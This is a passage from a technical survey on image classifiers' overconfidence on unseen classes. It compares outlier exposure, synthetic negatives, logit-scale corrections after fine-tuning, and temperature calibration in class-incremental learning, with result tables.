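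For 95.6% of test pictures, at least one of the five specialist networks gave the right answer, but averaging their probabilities gave the wrong answer for 60.4%. The networks were highly confident even on classes outside their speciality, so their wrong answers often outweighed the right one in the average.

Lee and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the other four networks to assign equal probability to every class on each picture. This alone reduced the error from 60.4% to 15.7%, while the share of pictures that at least one network got right hardly changed, at 95.5%. Letting the networks share some early features and simplifying the penalty with random labels reduced the error to 14.8%, slightly better than an ordinary ensemble's 15.3%. The gain was clearer with larger networks, at 8.8% against 10.2%.

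This is strong evidence that missing negatives caused the bad combination, since the specialists' own knowledge stayed about the same. But the penalty used training pictures of the same ten classes that appeared in the test, so the networks did not have to generalise to a class that was absent from all the training data. Lee and colleagues also tested the specialists on house numbers, which were in none of their training data, and the specialists spread their probability widely. They present this result as histograms, without a detection score.

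### Synthetic pictures between training examples

Other methods generate artificial negative examples close to the known classes, where real ones may be hard to collect. Tang, Du and colleagues look for places where a small step leads from one kind of training image to a very different one (*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, 2026).

They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and can turn a code back into a picture. They then spread points evenly through a space with the same number of dimensions as the codes, and assign each point to the code of one training picture using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. A point z goes to the code y_i with the highest value of y_i · z + h_i, and the method adjusts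 the offsets h_i until every code receives an equal share of the points.

This divides the space into cells, one for each training picture. At a boundary between two cells, the assigned code changes abruptly. Tang and colleagues keep the 10% of boundaries with the widest angle between the two codes. They blend the codes on either side, giving more weight to the nearer cell, and decode the blend into a picture. The resulting pictures look like mixtures of training pictures and make up half of each training batch.

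Tang and colleagues compared this method with the earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network throughout:

| Stand-ins | Test error | Confidence on house numbers | On classrooms | On CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 84% | 77% | 86% |
| Noise (CEDA) | 8.6% | 72% | 61% | 80% |
| Worst-case noise (ACET) | 6.9% | 82% | 65% | 82% |
| Real pictures (Outlier Exposure) | 6.8% | 56% | 69% | 81% |
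| Blended codes | 7.5% | 13% | 30% | 65% |

The blended pictures lowered confidence the most on all three outside collections, including CIFAR-100, where noise had failed. The comparison with older methods needs care because the results depend heavily on the details of training. Hein and colleagues had found that CEDA reduced confidence on house numbers from 80% to 33%, but here CEDA reduced it only to 72%.

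In Tang and colleagues' tables, their method raised test error by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 (from 23.0% to 27.7%), though they describe it as not sacrificing accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network's confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures also went up, from 56% to 62%.

Lower confidence on unseen classes did not always make them easier to reject. At a threshold that kept 95% of known-class pictures, the CIFAR-10 network still accepted 63% of CIFAR-100 pictures. On ImageNet, average confidence over five outside collections fell from 44% to 38%, and confidence on known classes rose from 80% to 89%. But the share of outside pictures accepted at the threshold that kept 95% of known-class pictures fell from 65% to 63%, and test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. A user with a fixed confidence threshold would benefit from the lower scores, but one who adjusts the threshold to keep 95%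 of known inputs would gain very little.

### Negatives for classes learned in stages

In class-incremental learning, the order of the tasks determines which negatives are available. Suppose head A trains on cats and dogs, and head B later trains on cars and trucks. If the system has stored some pictures of cats and dogs, head B can use them as negatives. Head A had no pictures of cars to use because it finished training before any arrived. Giving it low confidence on cars requires training it again, which could make it worse at classifying cats and dogs.

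A system with one shared softmax has the opposite problem. Its old classes get plenty of negative examples, but "car" gets far fewer because only a few pictures of cats and dogs are stored. This imbalance contributes to recency bias.

Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero (2025), in *CIFNet*, correct the new outputs without gradual training. CIFNet passes each picture through a frozen pre-trained network and keeps only the resulting features. Each class has its own output unit, whose weights come directly from a formula. Let x be the features of an example with a constant 1 added, and let t be its target, which is high if the example belongs to class c and low otherwise. Leaving aside a factor that weights the examples, the formula is

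w_c = (A + μI)⁻¹ m_c, where A = Σ x xᵀ and m_c = Σ t x.

The number μ keeps the weights from growing too large, and I is the identity matrix. These weights minimize the total squared error on the targets plus μ times the squared length of w_c. Since A and m_c are sums, the system can add each new example's contribution and then discard the example.

CIFNet keeps separate sums for each class and starts them when the class first appears. A unit for "car" that starts in the second task is trained with trucks as negatives but no cats or dogs, so nothing prevents it from giving a cat a high score. This happens even though there has been no forgetting in the units for cat and dog.

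The remedy is a buffer of 2,000 stored feature lists from earlier tasks, which takes up about 4 megabytes. CIFNet uses them to train only the new units and leaves the old units unchanged. Each stored example counts several times, to make up for the small number kept. If a new class has 500 examples and an old one has 20 in the buffer, each of the 20 counts 25 times.

Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero measured accuracy over all classes after the last task, with parts of the method removed:

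| CIFAR-100 split into | No buffer | Buffer without extra weight | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks of 5 classes | 19.4% | 36.6% | 59.3% |
| 10 tasks of 10 classes | 24.7% | 37.6% | 59.6% |

With 20 tasks, the stored negatives added 17 points, and giving them enough weight added another 23. The features were the same in all three versions, so missing negatives account for a large part of the errors here. However, the correction works in only one direction, so the unit for "car" learns to give cats a low score but the unit for "cat" never learns anything about cars.

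A classifier of this kind can also get negatives without stored examples if all classes share one A and the targets are 1 and 0. A picture of a cat then adds x xᵀ to A but nothing to m_c for "car". A new unit can use the running total of A, which already includes every old class as a negative. Later pictures also change A, so the old units get the new classes as negatives too.

Two related methods, ACIL and DS-AL, keep a shared matrix of this type and store no examples. With 20 tasks, they ended at 66.8% and 67.1%, above CIFNet's 59.3%. Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero attribute the gap largely to those methods' much longer feature lists, though the missing negatives for CIFNet's old units may also contribute. In a run with 50 tasks, ACIL and DS-AL each lost about 20 points after some updates before recovering, while CIFNet declined smoothly. Averaged over the whole run, the three methods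 were within about one point of each other.

### Whether the lesson carries over to unseen classes

The main objection to stand-ins is that a network may learn to reject only the stand-ins and whatever resembles them. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Their CIFAR-100 network's average AUROC rose by 15 points, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. A network trained on 365 kinds of scene improved from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 other kinds of scene, although its average over all the tests rose by 24 points. CIFAR-10 networks improved more on CIFAR-100 pictures, from 87.9% to 93.3%.

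A fair test must keep the classes used as stand-ins out of the test set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenOOD v1.5* that the first version of their benchmark had not done this, so the task became ordinary classification of classes the network had already seen. In the new version, they trained CIFAR networks with stand-ins from 597 ImageNet classes and tested them on other classes. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the stand-ins were the other 800 classes in the standard collection. The table gives AUROC with confidence as the score, before and after adding the stand-ins.

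| Trained on | Near unseen classes | Far unseen classes | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 94.8% | 90.7% → 96.0% | 95.1% → 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 81.4% | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 89.0% | 86.4% → 85.8% |

The CIFAR networks improved at least as much on near classes as on far ones, but this may not answer the objection, because one of the two near test sets for each network was Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures come from the same source as the stand-ins. The networks may have learned to recognise ImageNet pictures in general. For CIFAR-100, the other near set was CIFAR-10, on which Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no improvement using different stand-ins, so Tiny ImageNet may account for much of the eight-point gain. On ImageNet-200, where the known classes and the stand-ins came from the same source,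 the gain on near classes was only 1.5 points.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) make the objection more directly in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. In their small-scale tests, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 93.4% to 98.6%. They compared the network's internal responses to the stand-in outliers used in training and to the test outliers, and attribute much of this success to the overlap between these responses.

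They then moved to larger pictures, training networks on ImageNet and on collections of similar classes such as bird species or car models. With the largest logit as the score, ordinary training gave an average AUROC of 84.1% on unseen classes. The average fell to 80.8% when Places, a collection of scenes, supplied the stand-ins for unseen classes, and to 71.1% with YFCC15M, a much larger general collection of photographs. Places slightly raised the AUROC on the easier group of unseen ImageNet classes, from 80.3% to 82.4%, but lowered it on the easier group of unseen bird species, from 88.3% to 79.2%.

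Wang and colleagues found that the stand-ins resembled the test outliers less in these larger tests than in the small ones. That explains why the stand-ins stopped helping but doesn't fully explain why they did harm. A general collection of photographs may also contain birds and cars, in which case the penalty would lower the network's scores on known classes.

The objection is wrong in its strictest form. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary web pictures as stand-ins for unseen classes. Its AUROC rose from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis and from 97.9% to about 100% on photographed letters, though neither looks much like the stand-ins. However, these were easy cases, since the network could already separate them well from house numbers.

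Researchers who defend the approach reply that the stand-ins should be closer to the known classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested this by generating pictures close to the classes of CIFAR-100 and comparing them, as stand-ins, with house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. It used Tiny ImageNet as an independent test and concluded that near pictures are useful for training as well as for testing. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that detection improved significantly when they edited the stand-ins to look more like the known data. Without this editing, a network could tell the two apart by superficial cues and learn nothing about their content.

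Close stand-ins alone are not enough either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the stand-ins that were hardest for the network, detection improved for the most difficult outliers but got slightly worse for noise.

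## The view that mismatched score scales are to blame

In the two-head example, adding 10 to both logits of the car-and-truck head made the system call every cat a car or a truck, although each head could still tell its own classes apart as well as before. Some researchers think many real classifiers fail in much the same way. In their view, the network can still tell the classes apart, but the logits of one group of classes are too high to compare with the rest. If they are right, a simple correction after training would remove many of the errors without negative examples or changes to the network.

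The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a user adapts a trained classifier to new conditions by training it further on new data. That data often covers only some of the original classes. For instance, a camera trap at a new site may never photograph a rare species while its owner collects training pictures. The rare species is then an absent class, one that the classifier learned in pre-training but that has no examples in the fine-tuning data.

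In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on some of the classes greatly reduces accuracy on the absent ones. They present this as a dilemma, because the classifier needs the fine-tuning to cope with the new conditions. They treated the loss as forgetting and tried to prevent it during training. To do this, they separated the part of the training signal that reflects the new conditions from the part that distinguishes the classes, and tried to preserve the relationships between classes. Their strongest method also freezes the output layer and keeps the new network's answers close to the old one's.

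Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), a group with many of the same members, soon revised this diagnosis. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, they found that fine-tuning had damaged only one part of the prediction, and that adding a single number to some of the logits repaired much of the damage.

### Which part of the prediction fine-tuning damages

Let F be the sum of exp(z) over the fine-tuned classes, and A the same sum over the absent classes. The probability of an absent class c is then

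P(c) = exp(z_c) / (F + A) = [A / (F + A)] × [exp(z_c) / A].

The fraction A / (F + A) is the probability that the input belongs to any absent class, and exp(z_c) / A is the probability of class c given that the input belongs to an absent class. Kim and colleagues used the same product rule to separate task prediction from within-task prediction. To label an absent-class picture correctly, the network has to give the absent classes enough probability as a group and rank the right one highest among them.

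Mai and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. In one experiment, they took a 50-layer image network trained on photographs of 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on sketches of 500 of those classes, chosen at random. They then tested it on sketches of all 1,000. When the network had to choose only among the 500 classes absent from fine-tuning, its accuracy on sketches of those classes rose from 29.6% before fine-tuning to 55.2% after. When it could choose any of the 1,000 classes, its accuracy on the same sketches fell from 23.4% to 5.3%. So for half of the absent-class sketches, the fine-tuned network ranked the right class first among the absent classes but gave a higher logit to a fine-tuned class.

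They also tested the features with a classifier that ignores the output layer. It averages the features of labelled examples of each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average. Across the sketches and a second collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, its accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% after fine-tuning. The test needs labelled pictures of the absent classes, which the user lacks, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

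Mai and colleagues use a simple linear network to offer a preliminary explanation of why features for a class improve without any examples of it. One training step changes the features of a picture x by a weighted sum of the corrections for the training pictures. The weight of training picture x_i is the product x_i · x, so pictures similar to x have the most influence. If sketching changes the look of wolves and dogs in roughly the same way, training on sketches of dogs should also help with wolves.

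The improvement did not appear in every collection. On a collection of flower species, the nearest-average accuracy on absent classes fell from 92.1% to 88.5%. On a collection of textures, the fine-tuned network also became worse at choosing among the absent classes, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 50.7%. In these cases, correcting the scores cannot recover all the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

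### Adding one constant to the absent classes

The repair is to add a constant γ to the logit of every absent class before choosing the highest. This multiplies A by e^γ and leaves exp(z_c) / A unchanged, so it raises the absent classes as a group without changing their order. Suppose the network gives the absent classes 2% of the total probability, and 80% of that goes to the right class. The right class then has a probability of 1.6%, and the network chooses a fine-tuned class instead. With γ = 5, the absent classes get 75% of the total and the right class gets 60%, so the network chooses it.

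The idea comes from zero-shot learning, in which a classifier has to recognise some classes from descriptions alone, such as zebras from "striped, horse-like animals". When the classifier has to choose among all classes, it tends to choose those with training pictures because their scores are higher. Calibrated stacking corrects for this by lowering the scores of all those classes by the same amount. *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping* (2017) chose the amount on validation data and reported a large gain in accuracy.

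A larger constant γ raises accuracy on one group of classes and lowers it on the other, so accuracy at a single setting doesn't fully describe a classifier. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) varies γ over its whole range, plots accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other, and recommends comparing models by the area under the curve. Earlier work had tested the classes without training pictures only against each other. A model can do well on that test and still almost never choose those classes when all are available.

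In the fine-tuning problem, the user has no absent-class data for choosing γ, so Mai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it from the fine-tuning data alone. One, the average logit gap, relies on the observation that, before fine-tuning, wrong classes get similar logits whether they belong to the fine-tuned or the absent group. For each training picture, it takes the average logit of the wrong fine-tuned classes and subtracts the average logit of the absent classes. If those averages are 3 and −1, the gap is 4. The estimate of γ is the mean gap over all training pictures.

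Pseudo cross-validation instead simulates the problem by treating some of the fine-tuned classes as absent. It fine-tunes the original network on the remaining classes and finds the γ that balances accuracy between the two groups on held-out pictures. It repeats this with three different splits and applies the result to the network fine-tuned on all the available classes. Unlike the logit gap method, which works without extra training, this takes several more rounds.

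The table compares these estimates with a γ chosen on the test data. No real user could choose γ this way, but it indicates the best result a constant can give. ImageNet-R is the collection of renditions, and ImageNet-S is the collection of sketches. VTAB here means eight varied image collections, tested with CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures and text. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four picture styles, and its networks were fine-tuned on 30 of those kinds. All figures are accuracies averaged within each benchmark.

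| | ImageNet-R/S, fine-tuned classes | ImageNet-R/S, absent classes | ImageNet-R/S, all | VTAB, all | Office-Home, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% | 62.8% | 53.5% |
| Holistic-transfer method | 62.1% | 23.1% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning, γ from logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
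| Fine-tuning, γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuning, γ from test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| Fine-tuning on all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 82.1% |

On ImageNet-R/S, the logit gap raised accuracy on absent classes by 27 points and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by only one point. Pseudo cross-validation raised accuracy on absent classes by another 23.5 points but lowered it on the fine-tuned classes by 20 points, so the two estimates had similar overall results. Both beat the method of Tu and colleagues, which is much more complicated to train.

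On Office-Home the advantage disappears. The older method reached 72.0%, and even the best constant reached only 72.7%. The logit gap gave 65.0%, about one point better than the network before fine-tuning. On VTAB, a poor estimate from pseudo cross-validation lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, because accuracy on fine-tuned classes fell from 86.4% to 47.1%. Pseudo cross-validation is designed to balance the groups, which may not give the highest overall accuracy. Someone with only the fine-tuning data would not know in advance which estimate to trust.

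Some of the published ImageNet figures are inconsistent. Adding a constant cannot raise accuracy on absent classes above the network's accuracy when it chooses among those classes alone. In the detailed tables by Mai and colleagues, that limit averages 46.6% for the two collections, below both the reported 54.0% and 47.6%. The older method's overall accuracy of 47.5% also looks too high, since the two groups are about equal in size and their accuracies average about 43%. It is therefore somewhat uncertain how much adding a constant helps. Ordinary fine-tuning still has a larger area under the accuracy curve on ImageNet-R/S, at 0.44 against 0.32 for the older method. On Office-Home the two are almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.62.

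Even the best constant fell about ten points short of fine-tuning on all the classes, and eleven points short on VTAB. A mismatch in scale explains much of the damage from partial fine-tuning, but training on images of the absent classes would still have helped.

### Why the absent classes move together

The equations of training explain why one number can do so much. For a training picture with features f(x), the cross-entropy changes with the output weights of class c at the rate

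(p_c − 1[c is the label]) · f(x),

and each training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. An absent class is never the label, so its weights always move away from the features of the training pictures. If all the absent classes move by roughly the same vector −d, each of their logits for a new picture x changes by about −d · f(x). The absent classes keep their order, but they all fall behind the fine-tuned ones.

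Mai and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. The output weights of absent classes moved in nearly the same direction, while those of fine-tuned classes moved apart. They also measured how well fine-tuning preserved the relationships between classes, with 1 meaning no change. On the ImageNet collections, the measure was 0.999 for absent classes and 0.969 for fine-tuned ones. For sketches of absent classes, the logit of the right class fell steadily during training, but the highest logit among the other absent classes fell too, and the difference between them stayed about the same.

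The change −d · f(x) depends on the picture but γ does not, which is one reason to expect the repair to be incomplete. The vectors are also only roughly equal, since a class with a higher probability p_c moves further at each step.

Part of the mismatch comes from the length of the weight vectors, which grew more for fine-tuned classes. But giving every class a weight vector of the same length raised accuracy on absent classes only from 3.5% to 3.8% on ImageNet and from 22% to 30% on Office-Home. The directions of the vectors therefore matter too, and adding a constant to the logits corrects for both.

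Freezing the output layer, as Tu and colleagues recommended, prevented these weight changes but produced worse features. The nearest-average classifier reached 36.3% on absent ImageNet classes, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues suspect that training still lowers the absent classes' scores and, because the output weights are fixed, can do so only by changing the features.

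The results held for a range of settings with ordinary gradient descent. Adam and similar optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, needed small learning rates to produce similar results. Fine-tuning on related classes, such as 118 kinds of dog, improved performance on the other classes less than fine-tuning on a random selection. A vision transformer's accuracy on sketches of absent classes fell only from 21.9% to 19.3%, a much smaller drop than the 50-layer network's, so the size of the mismatch also depends on the network.

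This explanation shares with the one based on missing negatives the premise that fine-tuned classes score too high on pictures of absent classes because training included no such pictures to push those scores down. The two differ on the remedy. If the missing pictures have damaged only the scale of the scores, the user can correct the scale without finding replacement pictures. This correction works only if the classifier learned the absent classes before fine-tuning, because a class it never learned has no logit to raise.

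### Corrections for the newest classes

Old classes in class-incremental learning resemble absent classes, since later training includes few or no examples of them. Researchers in that field had already treated recency bias as a problem of scale. BiC (bias correction), from 2019, leaves the old classes' logits unchanged and replaces each new-class logit z with αz + β. It fits α and β after the main training, on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from old and new classes.

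In the earlier four-class example, the system gives a cat photo a logit of 4 for cat and 6 for car. If BiC learns α = 0.7 and β = −1, the car logit becomes 3.2 and the system predicts cat. BiC is more flexible than a single γ because it also changes the spread of the new logits, but it needs held-out examples of old classes.

Weight Aligning, from 2020, corrects the scores without using any examples. It computes the average length of the output weight vectors for old classes and for new ones, then multiplies the new weights by the ratio of the old average to the new. If the averages are 2 and 4, it halves the new weights, and the logit of 6 for car becomes 3. Equal lengths did not solve the problem on ImageNet-R/S, which suggests a limit to this approach. But the incremental systems also train on stored examples of old classes, which may leave a smaller difference in direction to correct.

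Both methods change which class scores highest, so they can improve accuracy. They work on classes that share one network. Separately trained heads are harder to make comparable, and standardising their logits has not been enough.

Correcting mismatched score scales can improve a classifier's choice of class and still leave its confidence inaccurate. *MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) measured the calibration of several systems on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. After ordinary temperature scaling, the calibration error was still 34% for BiC, which corrects the score scales, compared with 18% for iCaRL, which does not.

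### Temperatures for classes learned in stages

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address this second problem, though their names can make them sound more capable than they are. All are forms of temperature scaling, so they leave the predicted class unchanged. With T = 2, the cat photo's logits for cat and car become 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 6. The system still answers "car", but its confidence falls from 87% to 65%, which makes the wrong answer less harmful to a user who has set a confidence threshold. Adding 3 to the logits for cat and dog would change the answer to "cat".

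The main difficulty is finding data to fit the temperature on. The newest task can supply held-out examples, but the network is usually more accurate on that task than on older ones, so the resulting temperature is too low for the system as a whole. The network was trained on the stored examples of old tasks and labels nearly all of them correctly, so fitting a temperature to them raises confidence further. Keeping some stored examples out of training would help, but in a test on CIFAR-100, reserving a quarter of them cut accuracy from 56.3% to 53.6%.

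*T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) instead makes the stored examples harder. It changes each picture slightly, as in an adversarial attack, to push the network towards a chosen wrong class. This is the class with the nearest average features for an old-task picture, which makes the mistake easy to cause, and the farthest class for a new-task picture, which makes it hard. All the changes have the same strength, so the network makes more mistakes on the old tasks, as it does on real test data.

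To set the strength, the method fits a temperature to held-out examples of the newest task, then searches for the strength at which the altered new-task pictures give the same temperature. It then alters all the stored pictures with that strength and fits one temperature to them together.

With a system that simply replays stored examples, T-CIL cut the average calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 27.7% to 5.7%, while ordinary temperature scaling on the newest task cut it to 16.3%. It was essential to choose the right wrong class to move each picture towards, since the error was 16.4% when the method always used the nearest class and 14.5% when it always used the farthest. Accuracy stayed at about 56% throughout.

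T-CIL's benefit depended on the learning system. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding it to Weight Aligning raised the calibration error from 11.0% to 11.4%. Hwang and colleagues think this is probably because Weight Aligning already rescales the logits of the new classes.

A single temperature can also reduce the average calibration error while increasing the error on the newest task. In *DATS*, Serra and Buettner (2025) found that T-CIL greatly reduced the average over all Tiny-ImageNet tasks but raised the error on the last one by 17 points. A temperature high enough for the old tasks made the network underconfident on the new one.

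DATS therefore lets the temperature vary with distance from the newest task. The system keeps some held-out examples from every task and averages their features by class. The distance d_c of a class is one minus its cosine similarity to the closest new class, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The temperature for the class is

T = w_c · d_c + T_base,

and the method fits w_c and T_base by minimising the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. On Tiny-ImageNet, this reduced the average error from 38.1% to 11.8%, slightly less than T-CIL did in the same test, where it reached 10.5%. But DATS also reduced the error on the newest task, by 2.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it had the better average too, with 7.6% against 9.6%.

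In use, the true class is unknown, so DATS estimates one distance for a whole set of test inputs. It matches each input to the nearest class average, keeps just enough of the most common classes to cover at least 60% of the set, and averages their distances. This works if the inputs arrive in sets from the same task, as in the experiments. A mixed stream would get a single temperature for all its inputs, and most of the advantage over T-CIL would presumably disappear. Serra and Buettner note that the method may be less reliable when the inputs change quickly.

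MT-CC uses a very small network to assign each input one of two temperatures, based on the class probabilities, their totals for old and new classes, and the gap between the two highest logits. Yun and colleagues included the gap because their incremental classifier became more overconfident as the gap grew, while a classifier trained on all classes together did not. They train the small network on half of the calibration data and fit the final temperatures on the other half. An added penalty keeps the average confidence in each group close to that group's accuracy.

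They compared the methods with and without T-CIL's altered examples. The table shows the calibration error of the same replay system, averaged over the stages of learning.

| Method | Calibration data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.5% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| One temperature | Newest task only | 24.3% | 16.1% | 27.3% |
| Two temperatures (MT-CC) | Newest task only | 21.3% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
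| One temperature (T-CIL) | With altered examples | 15.3% | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| Two temperatures (MT-CC) | With altered examples | 10.2% | 4.5% | 15.8% |

Better calibration data made more difference than the second temperature on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the altered examples cut the single-temperature method's error by ten points, and adding the second temperature cut it by another 1.5. The second temperature helped more on CIFAR-10, where it cut error by five points.

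An input's true task did not reliably indicate the right temperature. When Yun and colleagues gave the system the task of every CIFAR-100 input and fitted a temperature for each task, the error was 5.9%, higher than MT-CC's 4.5%. Inputs from the same task evidently need different amounts of correction. BiC remained difficult, with an error of 27% even after MT-CC.

All three papers measure calibration on classes the system has learned. Good calibration should help a user who applies a confidence threshold to those classes, but a low calibration error on them does not show whether the system would reject an input from an unseen class.

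### Correcting scores to detect unseen classes

ElAraby and colleagues designed TOOD to correct the fall in old-task energy scores that they had found in iCaRL and other systems. TOOD computes a separate energy from each task's logits alone and corrects each energy before combining them, because applying one increasing function to every final score would leave AUROC unchanged.

The simpler version finds the average energy of each task's stored examples. It then adds a constant to each task's energy so that every average matches the newest task's. The final score is the highest corrected energy. A second version uses medians and also adjusts the spread of the scores.

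Suppose stored examples have an average energy of 6 for an old task and 14 for the newest task. An old-task picture has energies of 6 for its own task and 5 for the newest, while an outside picture has 3 and 7. If each picture's score is its higher energy, the outside picture scores 7 and the old-task picture only 6. TOOD adds 8, the difference between the two averages, to the old task's energy, which raises the old-task picture's score to 14 and the outside picture's to 11. Like γ, this constant raises the scores of classes that later training has lowered. TOOD uses it only to decide whether to reject an input, so accuracy on known classes stays the same.

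The next table gives average AUROC on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with the simpler version of TOOD. Dark experience replay stores old outputs along with old examples.

| Learning system | Plain confidence | Energy | Energy with TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| Dark experience replay | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| Weight Aligning | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
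| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

The largest gain over uncorrected energy was eight points, for dark experience replay, but that only made the energy score as good as plain confidence. Weight Aligning gained almost nothing, which makes sense if its logits were already on similar scales. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, TOOD raised BiC from 65.6% to 68.4%, but iCaRL only from 58.1% to 58.4%, below the 61.5% that plain confidence gave.

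The improvement comes from the constants that bring the tasks' energies to a common level. When ElAraby and colleagues adjusted only the spread of each task's energies, average AUROC was 3.6 points lower than with uncorrected energy. When they also brought the energies to a common level, it was 3.1 points higher than with uncorrected energy. On CIFAR-10, 50 to 100 stored examples in total were enough to estimate the corrections.

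Retraining sometimes did much better. Ten more training passes with Miao and colleagues' blended images raised iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 73.5%, seven points above TOOD, though that figure comes from a single run. The same retraining slightly lowered iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-100.

ElAraby and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which they could control the positions of the classes. TOOD improved average AUROC by up to 5.1 points when they added outputs to the classifier but left the data unchanged. It could not restore the separation lost when they made the classes overlap.

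## The view that the learned features are to blame

Some researchers think overconfidence on unseen classes starts in the network's features, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. Training favors features that help separate the known classes, so the network may never learn one that would only help distinguish an unseen class. The network computes its logits from its features, so if a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat produce the same features, they also produce the same logits. No later correction, such as a temperature or an added constant, can then separate the two photos.

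Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test pictures of these classes correctly. Then they showed it dogs. Dogs probably share the traits that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur or legs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The researchers tried to detect the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the features. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, gave dogs nearly the same range of confidence as trucks.

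Negative examples can change which features a network learns, but the new features may suit only those negatives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Averaging over uncertain last-layer weights did not solve the problem either. As Li and colleagues added pictures of the known classes, the weights became more certain and the averaging helped less, because the added pictures contained no information about unseen classes.

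### What training has reason to discard

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this claim for training sets drawn from a single domain, such as chest X-rays. They split each input x into two independent parts. One part, x_y, holds what a network needs to tell the known classes apart, and the other, x_d, marks the domain. Every training picture is an X-ray, so knowing that a picture is an X-ray is no help in choosing between diseases. They assume that training minimises

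I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

where z stands for the learned features and y for the label. I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures how much a reveals about b. Under this objective, the features pay a price for everything they retain about the input and earn a reward for what they reveal about the label. Retaining anything about x_d costs something and earns nothing. The best features that still determine the label therefore have I(x_d; z) = 0, and the network has lost all trace of the domain.

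Ordinary cross-entropy has no explicit term that penalises information about the input. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and it did not occur in their experiments. They fine-tuned a pre-trained 50-layer network on single-domain collections and set a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class pictures. About 39% of pictures from other domains passed, as did 62% of pictures of unseen classes from the same domain. The comparison did not include the same pre-trained features without fine-tuning. When they used another pre-trained network, DINOv2, without changing it, only 0.9% of pictures from other domains passed, but 80% of pictures of unseen classes from the same domain did.

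Yang and colleagues therefore use the pre-trained features to reject inputs from other domains, then the fine-tuned features to examine the rest. This makes no progress on the most difficult inputs, which are unseen classes from the familiar domain, because the theorem is about domains.

Earlier layers of the same network may also keep distinctions that the last layer loses when it compresses each class. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) tries to use these distinctions by averaging each class's features at several depths and scoring a new input by its similarity to those averages.

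### Fixed anchors and tight classes

A more direct remedy is to shape the features during training. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners* with GOD, a method for classifiers that learn classes in stages. They want each head to score its own classes high and everything else low, so that comparing the heads' scores is enough to assign an input to a task.

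An ordinary head learns a weight vector for each class. GOD instead gives each class a fixed anchor, a vector of length 1, and spreads a task's anchors as evenly as possible. With C anchors, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), so two anchors point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart and ten are about 96° apart. GOD also scales every picture's features to length 1. The logit of a class is the cosine of the angle between the features and the class's anchor, so the logits of all heads are on the same scale, from −1 to 1.

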